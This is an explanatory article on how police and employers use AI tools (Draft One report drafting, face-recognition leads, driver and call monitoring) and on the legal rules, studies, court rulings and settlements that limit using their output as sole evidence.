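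In 2025 the magazine Mother Jones requested public records to find out how departments had configured Draft One. Of the seven that responded, six had turned off the features that require officers to review their drafts. The exception was South Jordan, Utah, which asked for a minimum number of changes but let officers bypass the requirement. An Axon spokesperson replied that the company bases its development work on guiding principles "in key areas, including AI."

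Seven departments is a small sample, and "turned off" may overstate what some of them did. In the 2026 guide, seeded errors and the change threshold are options that an agency enables. If that was already true, some departments may just have left them off, though the result for the officer is the same. Departments also have an incentive not to use either feature, because they buy Draft One to save time and both features take time.

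Nearly every department that responded had also chosen not to restrict the tool by type of crime. South Jordan's officers used it for more than 900 reports between September 2024 and April 2025, on incidents ranging from welfare checks to kidnapping and assault. Police in Fresno, California, used it for more than 3,000 incidents in about five months. They told Mother Jones that it was going well and they were adding incident types in coordination with the district attorney. By contrast, the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, allows Draft One only where there is no criminal charge, and the one in Kent County, Michigan, allows it only for non-violent offences.

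Some departments have used the review features more recently. Warren used both seeded errors and a 10 per cent threshold in its 2026 pilot. When a reporter suggested that AI was therefore doing the bulk of the writing, the city's police commissioner, Eric Hawkins, called that "a fair statement", but added that officers must attest that the report represents their perspective. Phoenix began a 90-day pilot in October 2026, and a city councilwoman, Ann O'Brien, cited the error planted in each draft as the safeguard against officers just ticking a box. ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026) lists measures including overtime, response times, arrests and time spent writing, but not the accuracy of the reports.

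### Finding the reports, and finding the first draft

Draft One can add a line to each narrative saying that AI helped write it. In May 2024 Axon told police in Lafayette, Indiana, that it was making this line the default "in the spirit of transparency" and that they could easily turn it off, which they did. Two months later a Lafayette captain, Brian Gossard, wrote to Axon that he could "almost guarantee" that reports drafted with the tool had been used in plea deals. When Mother Jones asked which cases, the department said it could not locate any list.

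The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that campaigns against AI-written police reports, got a similar answer from Lafayette in an investigation published in July 2025. Palm Beach County, by contrast, had kept the disclosure line, so its records manager could find more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025 by searching for "Draft One". At the time, Axon gave agencies no simple way to list their AI-drafted reports, though it tracked them internally and exported the data for one Colorado department that asked. The 2026 guide describes an agency-wide report on Draft One use, which should fill much of this gap.

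A list still doesn't show which sentences the software wrote. Until late 2025 nobody could find out, because the draft was lost when the officer closed the browser tab. An Axon product manager said this was deliberate because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon official argued that officers using a word processor don't have to save every version either, so only the final report is normally kept. EFF replied that a word processor's drafts all come from one author, whereas Draft One produces text that someone else then edits.

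EFF is right that deleting the software's sentence differs from deleting one's own. An officer who deletes the software's sentence may have caught a fabrication, which a supervisor would want to know about, rather than just changed their mind about wording. Axon's argument has some merit, because every stored draft is another document for the defence to request and for prosecutors to review, but that extra work comes from the drafts being informative.

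Ian White, a police captain in Campbell, California, told KQED that errors are easy to resolve because the video is the "gold standard". Video can often show whether a report is true about what the camera captured, but not how a false sentence got there. An officer who missed a threat invented by the software was careless, while one who added the threat may have lied. Without the software's first draft, an officer who lied can blame the software, and an honest one may be unable to prove that the software was at fault. With the draft, the final report and the recording, an auditor can also count how many errors officers corrected and how many they let through.

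California now requires agencies to keep that draft. Under SB 524, which AW Attorneys' *SB 524* dates from 1 January 2026, each law enforcement agency must have a policy on official reports written wholly or partly with AI. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires such a report to:

- name the AI program and state prominently that "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence"
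- carry the officer's signature, verifying that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true

The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and what footage, if any, it drew on. The law also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement, so a lawyer shouldn't be able to treat a sentence the officer deleted as something the officer said.

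The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, and groups representing police chiefs and rank-and-file officers opposed it. Amendments in the Assembly added the provision about officers' statements and narrowed the audit trail, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The Act doesn't require seeded errors, a minimum amount of editing or limits on the types of case. Its audit trail doesn't have to include what the officer typed or dictated before the draft. Utah had passed the first state law on the subject in March 2025, requiring police to disclose their use of AI. Its sponsor, Stephanie Pitcher, a former defence lawyer, said most defence lawyers wouldn't know to ask about it.

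When California's governor signed SB 524, EFF pointed out that departments using Draft One would not comply unless officers saved the drafts themselves. Axon then announced a retention feature for December 2025, citing new legislation. It keeps the unedited draft but not the edited versions in between, which is enough for a comparison with the final report. The feature is off by default because, Axon says, agencies should update their policies before they start storing drafts. A Californian department that uses Draft One with the default setting will break the law unless it saves the drafts some other way. It may also break the law if it links each draft to the recording behind it, because Draft One would then delete the draft along with the recording, perhaps years before the report expires. Axon warns agencies about this.

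### What the studies found

Axon sells Draft One as a way to save time. At the launch, it quoted a police sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, who reported an 82 per cent fall in time spent writing reports. KQED reports that the department averages 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 without, a fall of 65 per cent.

In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested whether Draft One saves time in a preregistered randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, where Barter is a police officer. They assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, and measured how long each of 755 reports took from opening the template to submitting it. They found no significant time saving, and a comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year gave the same result.

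In the main analysis, reports in the AI group took about 30 minutes less on average, but the standard error was 40 minutes, so the result is compatible with anything from a large saving to a sizeable delay. A few reports that stayed open for a very long time probably caused this imprecision. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation of 47 minutes and got one of more than 500. Their analysis on a logarithmic scale is more informative because it reduces the influence of such reports. It gives a saving of about 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 20 per cent faster to 20 per cent slower. The trial therefore can't exclude a modest benefit, but the data aren't compatible with a saving near 82 per cent.

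The researchers suggest that officers already use templates for common offences, and that much of a report consists of entries for each person and piece of property, which Draft One doesn't fill in. Careful review also takes time. EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because checking the drafts used up the time it had saved.

For anyone concerned with the boundary, a large time saving would be more worrying than none, since an officer who finishes in a fifth of the time has had little chance to check the draft. But the lack of a large saving doesn't prove that officers were checking. Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed officers after the Manchester trial and found, in *Writing at the speed of hype*, that 48 per cent of those who had used the tool reported saving time. Axon's claim of about 300,000 hours saved also comes from surveys,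 in this case of its customers. Over 600,000 reports, that would be half an hour each.

Adams and other researchers reported a second experiment in 2026, which tested the quality of reports. They recruited 92 supervisors, all sergeants or above, who had an average of nearly 22 years' experience of approving reports. Officers had written 20 of the 80 reports with Draft One, and the supervisors made 354 ratings without knowing which reports these were. Overall quality did not differ reliably, but the AI-assisted reports scored significantly lower on accuracy (p = .038). Adams told the ACLU that this effect would move a typical report from about the 50th to the 36th percentile.

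The accuracy result needs some caution. It measures how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, not how many errors it contained when checked against the recordings. Accuracy was also one of six dimensions, and even with no real differences, six independent tests would give at least one p-value below .05 about 26 per cent of the time. All six estimates went against the AI-assisted reports. If the dimensions were independent, all six would point the same way by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, but they probably aren't, because a reader who dislikes a report tends to mark it down on everything.

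Axon had run its own double-blind comparison of Draft One narratives with officers' own. It rated completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence, but not accuracy, and Draft One did as well or better on all five.

The findings about the supervisors may matter more. They did no better than chance at telling which reports involved AI. They approved about 22 per cent of each kind at first reading, even though they rated the AI-assisted ones as less accurate and less complete. The ACLU takes some comfort from the study because experienced managers seemed to recognise the lower quality, but they did not send more of those reports back. These results give little support to a department that relies on a sergeant's approval to catch what the officer missed.

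### Prosecutors who refuse or wait

In September 2024 the prosecutor's office for King County, which includes Seattle, told local police that it would not accept any narrative produced with the help of AI, whether from Draft One or a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025), a brief for prosecutors, calls it the first American prosecutor's office to announce such a refusal.

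Daniel Clark, who wrote the memo, cited an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene, according to GeekWire. He acknowledged that officers must edit the draft and swear to it under penalty of perjury, but objected that some errors "are so small that they will be missed in review" (quoted in EFF, 2024). This is an objection to the stated purpose itself, because calling the text a draft doesn't protect anyone if officers can't reliably find its mistakes. Clark left room to reconsider as the technology improves.

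The refusal depends on police telling the office when they have used AI. If sergeants with two decades of experience can't recognise an AI-assisted report, prosecutors are unlikely to do better.

Connecticut's chief prosecutor, Patrick Griffin, has imposed a statewide moratorium on using AI to "draft, author and/or narrate criminal reports", with the support of the police chiefs' association and the state police. Mahony reports in *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software* that Griffin expects the tools to save money eventually but wants time to test them and write rules. His main worry is that the software will attribute words to the wrong speaker, which he told a community board could send someone to prison. Venegas saw Draft One make a harmless error of this kind in East Palo Alto, where it confused the speakers in a conversation held partly in Spanish.

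Connecticut's public defenders had proposed a law requiring police to label AI-generated reports and keep every draft. The moratorium made their proposal moot, and no proposal advanced in 2026, according to the Connecticut Division of Criminal Justice's *Chief State’s Attorney’s Community Engagement Board Gets Updates on Legislation, AI* (2026). The state's police standards council is to study the question.

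Other prosecutors accept the reports, with or without conditions. In Macomb County, Michigan, the prosecutor's office asks police to consult it first, and its list of safeguards includes labelling, meaningful editing and deliberately inserted errors. The undersheriff of Kent County told WXYZ that prosecutors there like the AI-assisted reports because they are often more thorough than those officers type themselves. The reports may well be more thorough, but they can still include a threat that nobody made.

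### The Maricopa County rulings

In November 2026 Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, questioned AI-assisted narratives in two cases. He was deciding whether the police had shown probable cause, the standard for holding someone after an arrest.

In the first case, a state trooper had arrested a man on 29 October on suspicion of drink-driving at over 100 miles an hour. The trooper's statement described a smell of alcohol, bloodshot eyes, all six signs of intoxication on an eye-movement test, and open containers in the car. It ended with a notice that the report had been "generated with assistance from Truleo AI", a competitor of Draft One, and that its facts came solely from the officer's account. Fenzel noted that the file did not include this original account. According to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*, he concluded that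 he could not "meaningfully weigh" whether the officer or the software had written the allegations. He could not determine probable cause and released the man.

Despite the ruling, the man was later charged. *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*, by Pereira and Watts, includes a statement from Raul Garcia, a representative of the state's Department of Public Safety. He said that troopers still author their reports and must check each draft against the camera footage, and that a supervisor then reviews it. If the trooper followed that policy, the evidence was probably sound, but nothing in the file showed that he or she had.

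The second case involved Draft One. Police in Gilbert, a suburb of Phoenix, arrested a woman on 12 November after a domestic disturbance, on one felony allegation and two misdemeanours. Fenzel found no probable cause for the felony, aggravated assault, because the narrative recorded no specific threats and no movement towards the alleged victim, a reason unrelated to AI. He found probable cause for the misdemeanours, but called the weight of the evidence "limited" because he knew so little about how much AI had contributed to the narrative.

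Gilbert's police told ABC15 that officers must verify everything in a report, that a supervisor approves it, and that they knew of no other commissioner in the county raising such concerns. The rulings come from one commissioner, and it is too soon to say whether other courts will follow them. The arrest also shows that the product's defaults may restrict little. Draft One blocks felonies and arrests unless an agency decides otherwise, so either Gilbert had lifted the restrictions or the officer had entered the case as something else.

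In both cases, Fenzel wanted to know how much of the narrative the AI had written. Neither a signature nor a disclosure line shows this. Comparing the software's first draft with the final report would mostly show it, but Arizona has no equivalent of SB 524. The rulings also penalise disclosure. Fenzel noticed both reports because they disclosed the use of AI, and a department that had switched off the disclosure line, as Lafayette did, would probably have had its narrative accepted without question.

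Two days before the Gilbert arrest, the county attorney's office had sent police agencies a model disclosure, while admitting that it didn't know exactly what judges wanted. An officer who signs it declares that they used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that they provided all the factual information themselves. That could be true if the officer wrote the account and software tidied it, but it is hard to reconcile with Draft One, which takes its facts from a transcript of everyone the microphone picked up and writes the narrative before the officer has written anything. An officer who signed the model text under a Draft One report would give the court a misleading answer to the question Fenzel asked.

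## Face recognition matches used as investigative leads

Police use Draft One to write up an incident after they have dealt with it. They use face recognition earlier, when they have a picture of a suspect but no name. The stated purpose of a match is to suggest someone worth investigating, and officers go beyond that purpose when they arrest the person without investigating.

### What a search returns

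An investigator supplies a *probe image*, usually a still from a security camera. The software compares the face with those in a database, typically of arrest photographs, and returns a ranked list of the most similar faces. An examiner then picks a candidate from the list or rejects them all. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), an investigation into how American police use these searches, describes a Michigan examiner who chose the wrong man, Robert Williams, from hundreds of photographs. She testified that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern", among other features.

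The software can return a list of possible matches even when the suspect is not in the database. Larger databases also tend to contain more people who resemble the suspect. If one person in 10,000 looks enough like a suspect to pass for him in a blurred still, a database of 250,000 people, roughly the number of mug shots in the St. Louis system, would contain about 25 such people, and at most one could be the suspect.

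A high similarity score can still point to the wrong person. In Florida, a police report recorded a 93 per cent match with Robert Dillon, who lived hundreds of miles from the crime, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). The score measures how alike two pictures are. The chance that they show the same person also depends on whether the suspect is in the database and how many other people in it look like him.

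Police departments therefore call the result a lead in their policies. The New York City Police Department states on its facial recognition Q&A page that a match "does not establish probable cause to arrest or obtain a search warrant", and that the detective must find other corroborating evidence. Every lead report in Detroit carries a warning that the result "IS NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION OF ANY SUBJECT".

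Both departments also require more than one person to review a match before it reaches the investigator. These reviewers look at the same two pictures, so they can catch a careless comparison, but they may all mistake a close lookalike for the suspect. Clare Garvie, a researcher who trains defence lawyers, told the Post that people are not very good at telling apart unfamiliar faces that look alike.

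### How a lead becomes an identification

In the Detroit arrests that Wessler described, the search found a lookalike and the witness then picked that person from a line-up. Philip Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, calls this "a rigged lineup" in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The detective can then apply for a warrant by reporting that a witness identified the suspect, without mentioning the search. The match and the identification are not independent evidence, because the same resemblance produced both.

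A line-up loses much of its evidential value when police found the suspect through a face search, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 60 per cent of the time when he is in the line-up. If police suspected an innocent man because his phone was near the scene, the witness might pick him 10 per cent of the time. An identification then multiplies the odds of guilt by six (0.6 ÷ 0.1), raising an even chance of guilt to 86 per cent. If police found the innocent man through a face search, the witness might pick him 50 per cent of the time. An identification then multiplies the odds by only 1.2 (0.6 ÷ 0.5), raising an even chance to 55 per cent.

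### The case against Christopher Gatlin

In December 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform in Pagedale, outside St. Louis. Feldman suffered a brain injury and told the detective, Matthew Shute, that he remembered almost nothing. Shute studied the security video and canvassed homeless shelters without success. Months later, he ran a face search on a still of one attacker in a hood and surgical mask, although the software's manual calls for high-quality images.

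The search returned several people, and Shute pursued Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent connection to the scene. Gatlin was in the database because police had arrested him for traffic violations and on a burglary charge that prosecutors later dropped. The city's policy described search results as "nonscientific" and barred officers from using them as the sole basis for any decision.

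In August 2021 officers showed Feldman six photographs. He narrowed them to two, then put Gatlin's on the discard pile and pointed to the other man. The detectives didn't immediately accept his choice, and Feldman brought Gatlin's photograph back, saying he wasn't sure. A second detective, Matthew Welle, prompted him to think about the attacker's complexion and to picture both men in a stocking cap. Feldman then picked Gatlin and looked up at Welle, who said "Okay!" and had him sign the photograph.

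Police had no other evidence when they filed their complaint, which stated that Gatlin "has been identified" but not how. He couldn't pay the $75,000 cash bond. He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off his ankle monitor while on conditional release.

Gatlin's public defender, Brooke Lima, learned of the search from the police report. Months after the arrest, an officer mentioned in a deposition that he had recorded the line-up. Judge Brian May watched the recording in February 2024 and immediately ruled that prosecutors could not use the identification. At the hearing, Lima asked Shute whether he thought this was a reliable way to identify a suspect, and he answered, "I do not." Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month, and Gatlin later sued. A spokeswoman for the St. Louis County police told the Post that the agency trains officers to find independent evidence and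 requires supervisors to review such cases. Shute declined to discuss the investigation, and Welle did not respond.

The city's sole-basis rule covered "any decision", and Shute seems to have had only the match when he chose Gatlin for the line-up. A detective could argue that the arrest itself satisfied the rule, since by then there was also a witness. A corroboration rule, which requires evidence not derived from the match, would have prevented the arrest. The case can't show how a well-run line-up would have turned out, because May found that Welle had steered the witness.

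### What the Washington Post counted

The Post used contracts, media reports and records requests to identify 75 departments that use face recognition. Forty of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests, and the records from 23 were detailed enough to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of those 23 departments, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these arrests went against the departments' own policies.

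The 65 per cent figure (15 out of 23) is a share of departments, not arrests. The Post gave no overall share of arrests that lacked corroboration, and a department with one such arrest could count the same as one with dozens. The other 17 departments had sparse records, so the share of all 40 that made an uncorroborated arrest could be anywhere from 38 per cent, if none of the 17 did, to 80 per cent, if all of them did. The 40 were also not a random sample of American police forces.

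Most departments declined to answer the Post's questions. Some denied arresting people on a match alone but provided no documents to support this. Others said officers can judge for themselves whether two photographs show the same person, which repeats the comparison the software has already made. In Florence, Kentucky, where the Post found four uncorroborated arrests, the prosecutor, Louis Kelly, defended letting officers "use common sense and available methods". One of the four people arrested had pleaded guilty to theft, so police may still arrest the right person without corroboration.

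Known wrongful arrests are weaker evidence than department records. The Post counted eight in January 2025, and Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* counted at least 15 in June 2026. The increase may mean that police are making more mistakes, or that more defence lawyers know to ask about a face recognition search. These counts leave out correct arrests, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many searches led to arrests, and few departments record this.

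The list also leaves out innocent people who plead guilty. Mayor told Fortune (2024) that defendants facing a match and a line-up result are often under heavy pressure to plead guilty. People who can prove where they were are more likely to appear on the list. Dillon had evidence that he was at work. Police first approached Gatlin eight months after the attack, and he had no evidence of where he had been.

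One of the mistakes was made by a Miami bank's investigator, who sent police footage of a customer, Jason Vernau, instead of the person who had cashed a fraudulent cheque. The software correctly identified Vernau, and he spent three days in jail. The other seven people on the Post's list are Black. Federal tests in 2019 found that some software misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men, though the most accurate programs now show much smaller differences. Police may also search for Black suspects more often, which would increase the number of false matches even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

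### The Williams settlement

Williams became a suspect after a 2018 theft from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police showed a line-up containing his photograph to a Shinola employee who was not present at the theft and knew the thief only from surveillance video. The employee picked Williams, and police arrested him. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, his lawsuit alleged that the detective obtained the warrant by leaving facts out of the application, and that the city had no face recognition policy at the time of the search.

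Detroit adopted its first face recognition policy in 2019. The policy allowed police to treat a match only as a lead, never as the sole basis for an arrest, and required analysts and a supervisor to check each match. In February 2023, police nevertheless arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking committed by someone who had not been visibly pregnant.

The city settled with Williams in June 2024, paying him $300,000 without admitting liability. The agreement is attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). It requires officers to establish probable cause by means other than face recognition, such as phone data or DNA. A match combined with a line-up identification is not enough for an arrest, which also needs "additional independent reliable evidence".

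Before a photographic line-up, a supervisor must ensure that reliable, independent evidence, not just a face recognition match, already links the suspect to the crime. The ACLU of Michigan describes a ban on line-ups based "solely" on a match, which leaves more room for weak evidence.

The witness must have seen the culprit in person, which would have ruled out the line-up in Williams's case. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect must show the photographs one at a time. Police may not include the photograph that the face recognition search returned or tell the witness that they ran a search. If the search returned a lookalike, a different photograph of that person will still resemble the culprit, so the requirement for prior evidence probably does the most to prevent a mistake.

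Police may now search only when investigating serious violent crimes or first-degree home invasions, so a shop theft no longer qualifies. Examiners must reject unsuitable images. If they find a candidate, they must record any editing of the probe image and how many other photographs of that person are in the database. That number can reveal a weak match. If the database holds six photographs of a man and only one resembles the suspect, the other five are evidence against the match.

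Two commanders must approve an arrest in writing. Officers must attach the lead report to any warrant request and give it to prosecutors if charges follow. A magistrate can then see that the suspect's name came from a face recognition search and how poor the image was. Detectives in units that use face recognition had a year to complete training on how searches work, what makes an image unreliable, and the evidence that the software is less accurate for people with darker skin.

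The settlement also required an audit of every case between February 2017 and August 2023 in which a match preceded an arrest or a warrant. Auditors had to record whether there was a line-up and what independent evidence supported the arrest. If there was no independent evidence, police had to notify the prosecutor. They did not have to tell the arrested person, although ACLU (2024) notes that prosecutors may pass the information to defence lawyers. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the department may not propose weakening its protections before then.

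### From 115 requests to nine

Detroit police made 115 search requests in 2020, and 60 per cent produced a possible match, according to BridgeDetroit. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* gives 136 searches for 2021 and 100 for 2023. The number fell to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, when only one search produced a lead.

The department attributes the fall to the new rules it introduced in August 2024. The rules probably contributed, but the police chief had already announced tighter policies in August 2023, after Woodruff came forward. The success rate also changed. If each search still had a 60 per cent chance of a match, nine searches would produce at most one match less than half a per cent of the time. Examiners may have become stricter, or officers may now request searches only in difficult cases. The department may also count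 a "lead" more narrowly than it once counted a "possible match".

A drop in searches gives officers fewer chances to break the rules, but it doesn't show that they follow them. The settlement governs what officers do with a match, and the department says it has no data on how often searches led to arrests or convictions. The reported figures imply that at most one search in 2025 could have led to an improper arrest, and someone would have to read that case file to find out whether it did. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had finished the audit of old cases but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings.

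Search counts can also miss searches that another agency runs. Detroit has spent nothing on its own software since 2022 and can use the Michigan State Police's system. The city says its public reports include searches on that system. When BridgeDetroit requested the state police's own count, the agency asked for $1,000 to produce the records.

Milwaukee's police had no formal policy on facial recognition and relied on other agencies to run searches. *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) reports that one member of the city's police oversight commission learned of this only at a hearing in February 2026. The department announced a moratorium the next day. It said it still considered the technology useful for finding violent criminals but valued public trust more. Cases involving earlier searches are still in the courts, according to *Despite police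 department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee’s criminal justice* (Blake, 2026).

### What police gain from a lead

Leads can be useful even if they are often wrong. A detective with a blurred picture and no suspects may save weeks of work with a list of five names that includes the right one, provided the detective checks all five. New York's police received 9,850 search requests in 2019 and found 2,510 possible matches, including matches in 68 murder cases and 66 rape cases. The department doesn't say how many were correct. Police also credit face recognition with helping to identify people who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021. Investigators in that case also gathered phone location data and social media posts, so they were using the searches properly, as leads.

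Britain's police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reached a mixed verdict on facial recognition searches of stored images in November 2026. Its report, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, calls the searches a valuable tool that gives results in seconds and reduces the need to publish suspects' pictures in the media. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that police request more than 300,000 of these searches a year, and that forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance.

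The inspectors also found that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it. In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the national police database, about a third did not know that a match falls short of the legal standard for evidence of identification. Only 13 per cent of eligible users responded, so the true share could be quite different.

New York has a different weakness, in its records. The city's police watchdog reported in November 2026 that the department's main face recognition unit had carried out about 26,000 analyses the previous year. The Intelligence Division runs its own searches, and its staff had marked about a third of those recorded in 2024 and 2025 as having no supervisory review. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* adds that the written rules on such reviews were ambiguous and that some units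 had failed to document peer reviews. The department says that it has since centralised the division's searches and that a match alone cannot justify an arrest. A 2025 city law now requires annual audits and records of any changes to an image.

### Lawsuits in 2026

Dillon sued in June 2026 over his arrest for allegedly trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Reason reports that the probe image was an officer's phone photograph of a screen and the restaurant's manager had recognised the man as a regular customer. Police had checked licence-plate readers, which had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the area. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the warrant application left out the plate search and the poor quality of the image. The Jacksonville sheriff's office, one of the agencies involved, declined to comment because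 of the lawsuit.

Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that the match came from software licensed to police in West Fargo, whose policy forbids relying solely on such results, but that the detective who sought the warrant worked for the neighbouring city of Fargo. If Lipps's allegations are right, the match passed from one police force to the other and the restriction on its use had no effect.

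In Reno, Nevada, officer Richard Jager arrested Jason Killinger in 2023 after a casino's system matched him to a banned customer. Killinger had several identity documents in a different name from the banned customer's, but Jager suspected that he was conspiring with someone at the state's motor vehicle department. Explaining away evidence against a match in this way is an example of automation bias. According to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager later testified that the arrest had needed corroboration and there was none.

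The clearest ruling came in November 2026 and concerned Florence, one of the departments in the Post's investigation. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank there. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition and chose Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, as the suspect. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an Argentine legal news report, says that Kilmer swore he had found Osorio's mug shot using "investigative tools". Osorio spent about two weeks in custody in January 2025. Prosecutors dropped the case that May after he showed he had been working in Nebraska.

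Osorio sued. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from personal liability unless they violated a clearly established right. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He compared trusting the software without question to trusting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions.

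Under Florence's policy, a match was a lead that could not establish probable cause without further investigation. Meredith reasoned that the policy had put Kilmer on notice, which helped Osorio's lawsuit even though the policy had not prevented his arrest. At this stage the judge had to assume Osorio's allegations were true, and Kilmer could still win immunity if the evidence shows that he did more to check the match. Meredith also saw good reason to believe the court would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had explained how he got Osorio's name. Detroit officers must now attach that kind of explanation to every such warrant request, and a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

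## Workplace monitoring and rules against using its output for discipline

An employer already knows the people it monitors, unlike police who use face recognition to look for a stranger. It also receives output about them every day and can punish them. The usual AI tools are cameras that flag risky driving and call-centre software that transcribes and scores calls. Employers generally introduce them for safety or coaching.

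The Lytx DriveCam, a common camera, has one image sensor facing the road and another facing the driver, according to World Socialist Web Site (2025), a partisan outlet critical of workplace surveillance. Its software looks for signs of distraction and warns the driver. When UPS tested equipment at four centres in Texas and Oklahoma, it said an in-cab sensor would sound an alert so that the driver could take "corrective action", according to FreightWaves' *UPS testing of telematics tools draws ire of union dissident group*.

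Driver-monitoring software can sound an alert in the cab without reporting it to a manager. If the software mistakes a glance at a mirror for distraction, the driver hears a pointless beep and carries on. The mistake becomes more serious once the employer stores the alerts and counts them.

### From coaching to pay and warnings

Amazon began putting Netradyne cameras in its delivery vans in 2021. The drivers work for contractors, called Delivery Service Partners, which Amazon scores every week. That year drivers told Vice that the cameras flagged them when another car cut in front of them or they checked a mirror, and that these events lowered the scores that bonuses depended on. Amazon said the cameras were there for safety and that accidents had fallen by 48 per cent in a pilot. If the cameras caused that fall, it would be a reason to use them to warn drivers, but it wouldn't show that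 any one alert is accurate enough to cost someone a bonus.

The contracting arrangement also means that Amazon produces the score but the contractor decides whether to keep the driver. Amazon can therefore say that it didn't dismiss anyone, and a contractor whose bonus depends on the score has a reason not to defend a driver against a doubtful alert.

A supervisor can listen to only a few of each agent's calls, but call-scoring software can score all of them, so even a low error rate can produce many wrong results. If an agent handles 1,000 calls properly in a month and the software wrongly fails 2 per cent of them, she gets about 20 undeserved fails. Each wastes a few minutes when used for coaching, but in a personnel file they look like a pattern, and a manager who wants to get rid of her can pick the worst five.

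The best-documented change of purpose is in New York City, though it involves vehicle trackers rather than AI cameras. The city installed Geotab trackers in 2017. In Williams's *BCB Rules City cannot use Geotab data against its workers*, an article in a union newspaper, a local union president recalls city representatives saying that the data would be used "just to monitor". In 2018, managers at several agencies began disciplining drivers based on that data alone. The union president says managers did not tell the unions that they might do this until March 2021.

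A sewage treatment worker missed a turning and ended up inside John F. Kennedy airport. His department sent him a warning letter for idling there, and his union took three months to get the letter removed. Nobody had asked him why he was there. The tracker seems to have recorded his location correctly, so a more accurate one wouldn't have helped.

### A gatekeeper for flight data

Airlines dealt with this problem long before AI cameras existed. Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), the American version of flight data monitoring, an airline routinely collects digital records of ordinary flights and checks them for events such as an approach flown too fast. FOQA compares recorded values with limits that people have set, so it is not an AI system, but its rule about who may know which crew was flying is relevant to workplace AI.

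The airline removes the crew's identity from the data. Only a gatekeeper, normally someone from the pilots' union, can link a flight to its pilots. If analysts notice an odd landing, the gatekeeper can call the crew, ask what happened and pass on the explanation without naming them. Managers can't discipline pilots they can't identify, so this arrangement, unlike a sole-basis rule, doesn't rely on managers' restraint.

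Since 2001, a federal regulation, 14 CFR 13.401, has also barred the Federal Aviation Administration from using data from an approved Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) programme in enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the agency gets aggregate data. The regulation doesn't stop an airline from disciplining its own pilots. Their protection from that comes from their union's agreement with the airline, so its strength can vary between airlines.

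Applying the exception also requires judging intent. The recorded data look much the same whether a crew descended too low deliberately or because they misread an instrument, which is one reason to have someone the crew will talk to.

A delivery company could copy part of this by having someone outside the line of management hold the clips and coach drivers privately, while the depot manager receives only totals. Coaching records would then stay out of personnel files because the people who write those files would never have them. Removing names from the clips instead would achieve little, because a depot manager can work out who was driving from the route and time. The company would need an exception for dangerous conduct, such as watching films while driving, and would have to decide who may invoke it.

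### The UPS clause

Most employers have no gatekeeper, so workers depend on what their union can negotiate into the contract. The Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023), which the union and UPS agreed on in July 2023, runs to July 2028 and treats each kind of monitoring differently.

| Source of the data | What UPS may do with it |
|---|---|
| GPS and telematics (vehicle tracking) | Use it in discipline, but not as the sole basis unless the employee was dishonest |
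| Forward-facing cameras | Nothing in discipline |
| Driver-facing cameras | Nothing: UPS must disable them and prove it on request |
| Driver-facing sensors | Sound alerts in the cab, and identify coaching needs in training or the first 30 days |

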